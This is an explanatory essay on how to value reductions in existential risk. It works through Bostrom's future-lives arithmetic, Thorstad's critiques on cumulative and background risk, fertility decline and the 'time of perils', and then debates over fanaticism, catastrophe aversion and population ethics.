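Large budgets can also do harm. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* feared that $100 billion a year, if spent badly, would leave the world worse off than no spending. None of the three studies includes possible harm in its main calculation. Shulman and Thornley's package would fail their cautious test if it had the 60% chance of doing good that Schmied gave AI safety work and its possible harms were as large as its benefits.

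### People who don't exist yet

All three baseline calculations leave out the generations that would never be born after an extinction. Jones left them out to show that even selfish people have reason to spend more. When he added future people equal in number to the present population, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American today, recommended spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

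Shulman and Thornley think governments should not go much further than ordinary cost-benefit tests justify. A government that gave overwhelming weight to preventing the loss of all future generations could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They propose counting future people only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that might help survivors rebuild civilisation. They also expect the most effective safety measures to pass cost-benefit tests, so a policy based on such tests would remove nearly as much existential risk as one that put future generations first.

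## Counting future generations: long-run models and their critics

Ordinary cost-benefit tests leave out the people who would never be born if humanity died out. These people are central to the calculation for longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today. A one-basis-point cut in extinction risk is worth 800,000 lives if only the 8 billion people alive now count. If future generations count too, it can be worth anywhere from a few million lives to more than 10³⁰, depending on how long humanity would last and how far it would spread.

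### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known figure comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper. He supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and left out space settlement and minds that run on computers. If each life lasts about 100 years, the total is

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves

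10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ = 100 million lives

in expectation. For the people alive today, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

In the same passage, Bostrom made a larger claim about a technologically mature civilisation, which he thought could produce at least 10⁵² lives. He gave that estimate a 1% chance of being correct and considered a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is

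1% × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

But Bostrom wrote that the reduction was worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too small.

A reader asked about the gap in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on the EA Forum. One reply confirmed the reader's arithmetic and concluded that Bostrom had underestimated the value. Another suggested he might have meant the old British billion, which is a million million. That doesn't close the gap, because the calculation then gives 10²⁴ lives and the wording gives 10²⁶. Bostrom most likely made a slip, but it doesn't affect his argument, since 10²⁰ lives would outweigh the present population just as easily.

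Newberry's central estimate in *How many lives does the future hold* is about 10³⁰ lives. It combines a scenario in which humanity stays on Earth with three in which it settles space, and Newberry warned that it rests on several simplifying assumptions.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives make the world better, but he objects to how longtermists count them. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that longtermists focus on cumulative risk, ignore background risk and overlook how populations change.

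Period risk is the risk in one stretch of time, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the risk that a catastrophe happens at least once over many such periods. If the risk is the same in each of N centuries, then

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − period risk)ᴺ

Bostrom's billion years are 10 million centuries. A project can lower the cumulative risk over that time by 10⁻⁸ only if humanity ends up with at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all of it. With a constant risk r in each century, this requires

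(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

r ≈ 8 × ln(10) ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.00000184

The risk per century can therefore be at most about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which corresponds to a survival chance about eleven times higher.) Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years is about 90,000 times as large. A reduction that looks negligible as a change in cumulative risk would be an enormous achievement if it had to come from making every century safer.

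People alive today cannot keep extinction risk low for all future generations on their own. Thorstad points out that a generation that takes a 1 in 10 risk takes as much risk as 100,000 generations at one in a million each. Later generations would have to keep the risk down even though each would bear only a small part of the harm if they failed, and nobody today can monitor or punish them.

This is a fair warning about what Bostrom's future requires, but it doesn't refute his calculation. A project that prevents a catastrophe this century doesn't also have to make the next 10 million centuries safe. They could become safe for other reasons, and then his calculation holds. Bostrom left out the probability of that happening. If it is 5%, his estimate of 100 million lives falls to 5 million.

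### The value of surviving one century

How much a reduction is worth if the danger never goes away can be calculated with a model that Thorstad took from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad gave every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of it:

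v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value plus the expected value of the future after it, which add up to v/r. The value of a risk reduction this century follows directly:

value of an absolute reduction d = d × v ÷ r

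value of a relative reduction f = f × v

The second formula doesn't contain r, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. The first formula is stranger, because a one-basis-point reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. People who argue that humanity is in great danger may therefore be weakening the case for reducing that danger, unless they also expect it to pass.

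In Bostrom's example, a billion people who live 100 years each make a billion lives per century. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 billion lives, and his 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Constant risk shrinks the other long-run totals too. The table gives some of the futures that Thorstad collected from Bostrom and from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, with his recalculated totals:

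| Assumed future | Lives per century | Centuries | Lives without extinction risk | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | Expected lives at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

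The last two rows still look astronomical at 20% risk per century, but only because Thorstad generously assumed that the full population exists from the start. Crossing the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years, and the chance of surviving that long at that level of risk is about 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹.

Thorstad also tried assumptions that should favour longtermists. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, a 10% relative cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At 0.2% risk, it would be worth 49,950 centuries, so growth helps a great deal, but only when the risk is already low. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which no known project could do, is worth five-ninths of a century at 20% risk.

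### Background risk in a biosecurity model

Preventing one kind of catastrophe saves fewer future lives if another kind would soon have followed. Thorstad showed how much this background risk can matter by reworking a model of spending on protection against engineered and natural pathogens. The model comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which concluded that saving a year of life would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars. An earlier analysis of a $1 billion asteroid defence system, cited in the paper, had found a similar cost of about $2.50 per life-year.

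Their formula is

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, $250 billion. N is the number of extinctions that biological causes would bring about per century, which is practically the same as a probability when it is small. L is the number of life-years at stake, 10¹⁶, from 10 billion people living for a million years. R is the relative reduction in biological risk, which they assumed to be 1%. With a biological risk of 2% per century, the cost is

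$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

Thorstad kept these inputs but added the risk of extinction from all causes, r, of which b is biological. A century of human life contains 10¹² life-years. If the spending lowers biological risk by 1% in every century, it adds

10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r × (r − 0.01b)] life-years

If it lowers the risk only in this century, it adds

10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r life-years

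The next table gives the cost per life-year for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ranges of biological risk. It corrects two errors in Thorstad's tables, which list $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50 and $13 where his own limit on b gives $25.

| Biological risk per century | Original model | Every century, 20% total risk | Every century, 1% total risk | This century only, 20% total risk | This century only, 1% total risk |
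|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $0.25–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $31–1,600 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |

(With a total risk of 1%, biological risk can be at most 1%, so the first row stops there.)

At a total risk of 20%, the spending looks 400 to 2,000 times more expensive than in the original model. Thorstad compared the results with about $100 per life-year, his rough figure for the best global health charities. If the spending affects only this century, it is more cost-effective than those charities only when biological risk is high and total risk is low.

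At a total risk of 1%, lowering biological risk in every century costs almost exactly as much as in the original model, because two changes happen to cancel out. Expected survival falls from 10,000 centuries to about 100, but there is a benefit in about 100 centuries instead of one. The original formula counts only one century's biological risk, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison.

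Thorstad also criticised the model for estimating N and L separately and then multiplying them. The two are connected, because a future with frequent catastrophes contains fewer people. Multiplying a high average risk by a high average population amounts to assuming a world that is both very dangerous and very long-lived.

The same problem affects the argument from asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost only 14 cents per expected life saved. In *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*, a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, one participant argued that this example answered Thorstad's doubts about longtermism, since anyone can donate a dollar to asteroid monitoring. Others replied that most longtermists favour work on AI, where the effects are much harder to predict. One added that if the near-term risk from AI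 is as high as many longtermists believe, watching for asteroids loses much of its long-run value.

### How many people will be born

Long-run totals usually assume that the population will stay near the number that Earth or space could support. Demographers don't expect this. Worldwide, women had more than five children on average in 1965 and about 2.3 by the early 2020s. The replacement rate, which keeps a population stable, is about 2.1 in countries with low mortality. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world rate is already 2.2 or lower and may fall below replacement in 2026, Red Star News (红星新闻) reported. They forecast an earlier population peak than the UN does. They found fertility falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them.

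The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad relies on, assumed that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In their projection, 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's scenario, in which humanity lasts 500 million years with a population of 10 billion, has 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives, about two million times as many.

A rough calculation shows why the total is so low. At 134 million births a year, about 4 billion people are born in 30 years, roughly one generation. If each generation is 1.66/2.1, or 79%, as large as the one before, the generations add up to

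4 billion ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 19 billion births

With 1.8 births per woman, the same calculation gives 28 billion, close to the 30 billion that Geruso and Spears found for that rate. A small shortfall in fertility has the same effect as a constant risk of extinction, because both multiply the expected number of people by a number below one in every generation.

Population decline could reverse if groups with many children come to make up a growing share of humanity, or if technology makes raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preference for large families. Washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt a reversal in the next century or two, but weak evidence about the next million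 years, when almost any trend could end.

Christian Tarsney modelled a future in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. He compared spending $1 million on humanity's survival with spending it on a guaranteed gain of 10,000 healthy life-years. Spending on survival was better as long as the later risk of extinction stayed below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century.

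Thorstad changed only the speed of expansion. He supposed that settlers need about a thousand years to fill a planet before they have reason to travel another five light-years, which makes expansion 20 times slower. The risk then has to be below about 0.145% per century. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so in this model the value of survival is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed divided by the fourth power of the annual risk. A 20-fold slowdown therefore greatly reduces the value of survival, but a ninefold fall in the risk offsets it.

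Digital minds could avoid the demographic problem. Thorstad notes that, unlike humans, they might be programmed to value expansion, so they could come much closer to filling the available space. He also considers the possibility that, if a shrinking population is the main limit on the number of future lives, raising fertility could matter more than preventing extinction.

### Whether the danger will pass

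Extinction risk could be high now and very low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Thorstad accepts that a short period of this kind would rescue the longtermist case. In *High risk, low reward*, a revised version of his 2022 paper, he calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% of its size when the risk is 20% for a certain number of centuries and then drops:

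| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries of value | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk afterward has to be very small. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put everything into surviving. If it lasts a year, survival is practically impossible, and it is better to enjoy the time that remains.

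Thorstad doubts such a fall in risk is coming. Sagan and Ord hoped humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. He also considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend a growing share of their resources on safety until the risk approaches zero. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who expect a catastrophe mostly blame new technology. It also assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they clearly don't now.

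The third hope is space settlement. Spreading to other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the total risk over the next century at 1 in 6, with all natural risks accounting for only 1 in 10,000. Rendall (2024) replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that distance would also protect people from wars and hostile AI. Some settlers would probably cut off contact with everyone else, and only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

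A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* objected that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably reach the rest of the Solar System, where settlements would be more fragile. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. The objection is convincing for settlements near Earth and less so for those around other stars, but nobody will reach other stars soon. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century until then, humanity has about a 1 in 10 chance of lasting a thousand years.

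Thorstad's argument has a large gap on AI. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting one well-meaning authority in charge of preventing catastrophes. Many longtermists consider this the most likely way for the danger to end.

Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that persist, such as nuclear war, which remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, from risks that come with a transition. The arrival of superintelligence may be one of these transitions. If humanity gets through it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger may be over for good. A model that repeats the same AI risk every century exaggerates the chance of extinction.

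Treating AI as a one-time danger only slightly more than doubles the value of a given reduction in risk. With Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is 7.4% this century. If AI risk disappears after this century and the other risks continue at that rate, a reduction of one basis point is worth 13.5 million lives, assuming 10 billion lives per century. If the full 1 in 6 risk continues forever, the same reduction is worth 6 million. A very long future therefore requires the other risks to fall as well.

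Rendall's more powerful argument is about uncertainty. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the figure at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should average the two chances of survival:

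(0.0045% + 36.8%) ÷ 2 ≈ 18%

That is about 4,000 times the chance of survival under Stern's rate alone. Almost all of the combined chance comes from the lower rate, because over long periods only the low-risk possibilities contribute much. Averaging the two rates before calculating survival would give a rate of 0.055% a year and only a 0.4% chance of survival.

The same reasoning answers much of Thorstad's case. Rendall thinks it is reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgement but was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

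Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Together these make a project's value 100 times smaller, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10³⁰ lives or more. Adelstein treats falling birth rates the same way, since even a 1% chance that humanity will fill the available space divides the value by only another 100.

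The arithmetic is right, and Thorstad's models don't include this kind of uncertainty. But the replies make the case for reducing risk depend on a later period of lasting safety and a population that doesn't shrink, and nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of either. Most of the value of reducing risk also comes from unlikely outcomes, so the case depends on how much weight small probabilities deserve.

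A modest probability that risk disappears also doesn't always restore the original conclusions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all risk disappears after this century and stays gone for the whole period Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered. Their spending then costs about 20 times their original estimate, even if the risk now is 20%. That is $2.50 to $10 per life-year if biological risk is 0.5% to 2%, which is excellent value. For the middle range of biological risk, it is about $360 to $1,000 per life-year, several times the cost of the best global health work.

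### One basis point in different futures

A single example shows how much the assumed future matters. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and a project lowers this century's extinction risk by one basis point. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth 10 billion ÷ 0.2, or 50 billion lives, so the project saves

0.0001 × 50 billion = 5 million lives

Now suppose the risk vanishes after this century and humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries. Survival is then worth 100 trillion lives, and the same project saves 10 billion. Someone who gives this safe future a 5% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should combine the two:

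5% × 10 billion + 95% × 5 million ≈ 505 million lives

| Assumed future | Lives saved by one basis point |
|---|---|
| No further risk, but birth rates stay low (25 billion future births) | 2.5 million |
| 20% risk in every century | 5 million |
| 0.1% chance of 10,000 safe centuries, otherwise 20% risk | 15 million |
| 1% risk in every century | 100 million |
| 1% chance of 10,000 safe centuries, otherwise 20% risk | 105 million |
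| 5% chance of 10,000 safe centuries, otherwise 20% risk | 505 million |
| 5% chance of 10 million safe centuries, otherwise 20% risk | 500 billion |

The project is the same in every row, yet the highest figure is 200,000 times the lowest. Estimates of what one AI safety worker achieves range from 0.02 to 50 microdooms, a factor of only 2,500. A figure for future lives therefore depends far more on the assumed future than on the size of the risk reduction. For example, in the row with 505 million lives, 500 million come from a 5% chance, which is a guess.

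## Whether expected lives and saved lives are worth the same

Suppose a government can either save 8,000 people who would otherwise die this year, or lower by one in a million the chance that all 8 billion people die this year. Each option saves 8,000 expected lives, but the first will certainly save 8,000 people, while the second will almost certainly save no one.

Treating the options as equal requires three assumptions: that every life saved adds the same value, no matter how many other people live or die; that a one-in-a-million chance of a result is worth exactly a millionth as much as the result itself; and that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. Philosophers and economists have challenged all three, and their objections don't all favour the same option.

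A good argument for valuing expected and saved lives equally is that, if nobody knows who the 8,000 are, either option gives each of the 8 billion people the same one-in-a-million chance of rescue, so a self-interested person has no reason to prefer one. But options that are equally good for each person in advance can still differ for the group. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives the example of a climate change that will harm either the low latitudes or the high ones and benefit the other. Expected wellbeing need not fall for anyone, but wellbeing is certain to end up much worse distributed.

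### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would treat a small enough probability as zero. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should do this however much is at stake, because those who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that a rational person may ignore such probabilities but doesn't have to.

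Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an example that shows the appeal of this. A donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Its expected value is higher, and would still be higher if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria. Most people find that absurd. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general principle that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than any sure benefit if the prize is large enough.

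Wilkinson nevertheless defends fanaticism, because the alternatives also have absurd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of winning is below 1 in 10²¹, and the ticket holder dies that night.

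There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is to refuse at least one swap, even though it offers a vastly larger prize for slightly more risk. They call this timidity. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Timidity has strange results. If the government ignores probabilities below one in a million, it must treat a chance just under that threshold of saving all 8 billion people as no better than a chance just over it of saving one person. If it instead puts an upper limit on the total value of good lives, the importance of saving people here can depend on how many happy people once lived in distant galaxies. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that every rule for deciding which small probabilities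 to ignore leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

Recklessness has its own problems. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can pay out, and every winner would want to exchange the prize for another play. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism conflict with it, although narrower versions support it. He thought all the consistent positions were very strange.

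The government doesn't have to settle this debate, because someone can reject fanaticism and still take the government's gamble seriously. Fanaticism concerns arbitrarily small probabilities of arbitrarily large prizes, whereas this gamble offers a one-in-a-million chance of saving at most 8 billion people.

### Whether one in a million is tiny

Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon ignored anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and his contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Both would have ignored a chance of one in a million. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a coin lands tails 50 times in a row. One in a million is 2 billion times larger, so Monton would count it, even though he firmly defends ignoring small probabilities.

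People often act on risks of about this size. The forum post "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out that pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a crash on fewer than one flight in a million. People also vote in national elections where a single vote has less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. By the post's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking has about an 8-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, so someone who does it every day for 70 years has an almost one-in-five chance of being injured at least once.

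*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that such examples prove less than they seem to. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so people may wear seatbelts to reduce that larger risk rather than because they calculate the risk of each journey. Precautions like fastening a seatbelt also take only a few seconds, while choosing the gamble means letting 8,000 people die. Everyday caution shows that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to count, but not that people would give up something as valuable as 8,000 lives for it.

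Wilkinson gives a reason to distrust the feeling that a one-in-a-million chance is practically zero. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. People who barely react to a ten-thousandfold difference in probability are poor judges of how small a probability must be before it can be ignored.

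#### A small chance or a small change

If extinction risk is 3%, the government's gamble lowers it to 2.9999%. Neither extinction nor survival is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes doesn't affect the choice. To dismiss the gamble, the government would have to ignore small changes in probability.

Ignoring tiny probabilities goes wrong when many people contribute. If 10,000 projects each lower extinction risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million lives. Ignoring each project would mean losing that whole benefit. The *Summary* of philosopher Petra Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future makes the same point with an asteroid heading for Earth. Humanity has many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work, but launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen concludes that people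 should consider the chance that the whole group makes a difference.

A commenter on the *Summary* saw no good reason for a utilitarian to do this. One person can't choose what everyone else does, so the group's probability isn't a feature of any option that person has. This is a serious problem for people who ignore small changes but want to make an exception for teamwork. People who use expected values don't need the exception, because they already count each project's one in a million in full and can add up the 10,000 projects.

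Real projects also don't come with a known probability. Several commenters on the post about small probabilities thought a gamble is suspicious when little evidence supports its probability, however large or small it is. Astronomers could have good grounds for a 1-in-a-trillion estimate about asteroids, whereas a guess about one year of AI safety research might multiply five inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of ten. The post's author would lower the estimate to allow for this, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then use it as usual. That seems right, and it means the gamble is worth fewer lives, but not zero.

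### Deaths that come together

Extinction kills everyone at once. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney defined two preferences a planner might have about how deaths are distributed. Risk equity is a preference for spreading the risk of death evenly among people. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding large numbers of deaths at once, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same.

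Keeney showed that wanting to share risk fairly conflicts with wanting to avoid many deaths at once. Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other will not. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk is fairer and keeps the expected number of deaths at one, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) pointed out that this result assumes independent risks. If a coin toss decides which of the two dies, each faces the same risk and they cannot both die.

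A catastrophe-averse government would take the gamble, because no event would concentrate deaths more than extinction. A government that cares about risk equity has no reason to prefer either option if the 8,000 could be anyone. If they all live in a town below a failing dam, it has a reason to save them, because they face certain death and everyone else faces a much smaller risk.

Fleurbaey argued that shared deaths should count for less. He compared three hazards that threaten two people, each with one expected death. In the first, exactly one person dies. In the second, each has an independent 50% risk. In the third, either both die or neither does. If society dislikes inequality in how people's lives turn out, preventing the first hazard is most important and preventing the third is least important, because the third leaves neither person worse off than the other and has the highest chance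 of killing nobody.

To apply his method to the 8,000 lives, suppose that everyone lives to 80 if nothing goes wrong, that victims die at 40, and that society judges an outcome by the harmonic mean of all lifespans, which gives extra weight to short lives. If everyone dies at 40, the mean falls by 40 years, so a one-in-a-million chance of this lowers it by 0.00004 years in expectation. If 8,000 people, or one in a million, are certain to die at 40, the mean falls by 0.00008 years. Saving the 8,000 is therefore worth twice as much as removing the one-in-a-million risk, which is worth the same as saving 4,000 people for certain.

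Fleurbaey considers catastrophe aversion an illusion. He thinks it appeals to people because they worry that a disaster for one generation would endanger the next, and that counting later generations directly is the right way to account for this worry. If he is right, a government that counts future people and also adds a penalty for catastrophes may count the same harm twice. But his model has a fixed population, so it can't measure how bad it would be if later generations never existed.

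Survey evidence on what the public prefers is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a survey in which people chose between the certain loss of one unidentified person out of N and an independent 1/N risk for each of the N people. Most respondents preferred the certain loss, a preference called catastrophe aversion. The wider literature contains more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. The survey's choice also differs greatly from one about extinction, because in a large population the independent risks lead to two or more deaths only about 26% of the time.

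### What extinction adds to the deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and Earth could stay habitable for another billion years.

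In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. Counting only deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times worse than the step from the first war to the second. If the survivors of the first war would have rebuilt and 100 trillion people would have followed, counting those future lives too makes the second step more than 12,000 times worse than the first.

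Parfit's ranking depends on survivors being able to repopulate the world. If birth rates instead stayed low permanently, today's 8 billion people would have 25 billion descendants, and 80 million survivors would have only 250 million. The first war would then cause 99% of the total loss, whether or not future people count. The government's two options would also remain equal. The gamble saves 25,000 future lives in expectation, but the 8,000 people are a millionth of humanity, so saving them should also lead to about 25,000 descendants.

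#### The total view

People who accept the total view judge an outcome by adding up the value of every life ever lived. If the population can recover, they usually think the gamble is worth far more than 8,000 lives. The earlier estimates, scaled down from one basis point to one in a million, put its value at about 50,000 lives if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and about 5 million if there is a 5% chance of 10,000 safe centuries.

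Counting future people can change which use of money saves more lives. By one of Kosonen's estimates, $10,000 spent on bed nets saves 2.5 lives, while $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion. The AI safety spending saves an expected 0.8 lives if 8 billion people are at stake, but it does better than bed nets if counting future people raises that number above 25 billion.

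The main objection to the total view also comes from Parfit. The view implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Wilkinson still finds the total view much more plausible than its rivals. The view also doesn't always favour preventing extinction. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, its value is negative, and the gamble could be worth less than 8,000 lives or even do harm.

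#### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been conceived, so extinction this year is exactly as bad as 8 billion deaths and the two options are equal again. If only people alive now count and the catastrophe would happen in 2100, the gamble's expected value falls to about 1,500 lives, because few of today's people would still be alive then.

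This view has trouble explaining why it seems wrong to create someone who will do nothing but suffer, since that person wouldn't otherwise exist. Defenders can say that bad lives count against creating people while good lives don't count in favour. But then extinction would have a large benefit, since it would prevent every bad future life, and the loss of the good ones wouldn't count against it. Few people who hold person-affecting views want to accept that.

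A person-affecting view does not avoid fanaticism either. Wilkinson notes that if the value of one person's life has no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormously long life for someone who already exists can outweigh any sure benefit.

Someone who is unsure which view is right might average them. With 90% confidence that only existing people count and 10% confidence in the total view, the gamble is worth

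90% × 8,000 + 10% × 5 million ≈ 507,000 lives

Almost all of this comes from the view the person thinks is probably wrong. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle moral uncertainty this way, giving any credence at all to a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

### How much the gamble is worth on each view

| View | Lives saved for certain that equal the gamble |
|---|---|
| Only deaths count, at their expected value | 8,000 |
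| Total view, 20% risk in every century | 50,000 |
| Total view, 5% chance of 10,000 safe centuries | 5 million |
| Catastrophe aversion | More than 8,000 |
| Inequality aversion (harmonic mean of lifespans) | 4,000 |
| Only people alive now count, extinction in 2100 | 1,500 |
| Changes of one in a million don't count | 0 |
| Any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs every finite one | No finite number |
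| A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C | Possibly no single number |

In the last two rows, the gamble has no useful equivalent in lives saved. If human survival might lead to infinitely many good lives, saving any finite number of people can't match the gamble. But saving the 8,000 people might also slightly raise the chance of that infinite future, so the comparison would depend entirely on which option raises it more.

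### The two buttons

Some critics think these conversions make the deaths of real people look negligible. In a thought experiment called "Bostrom's altruist", a critic of longtermism imagines two red buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and another that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. According to the critic, Bostrom would have to call anyone who didn't push the second button a moral monster. The critic also objects to a passage in which Bostrom described the world wars and the worst epidemics as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

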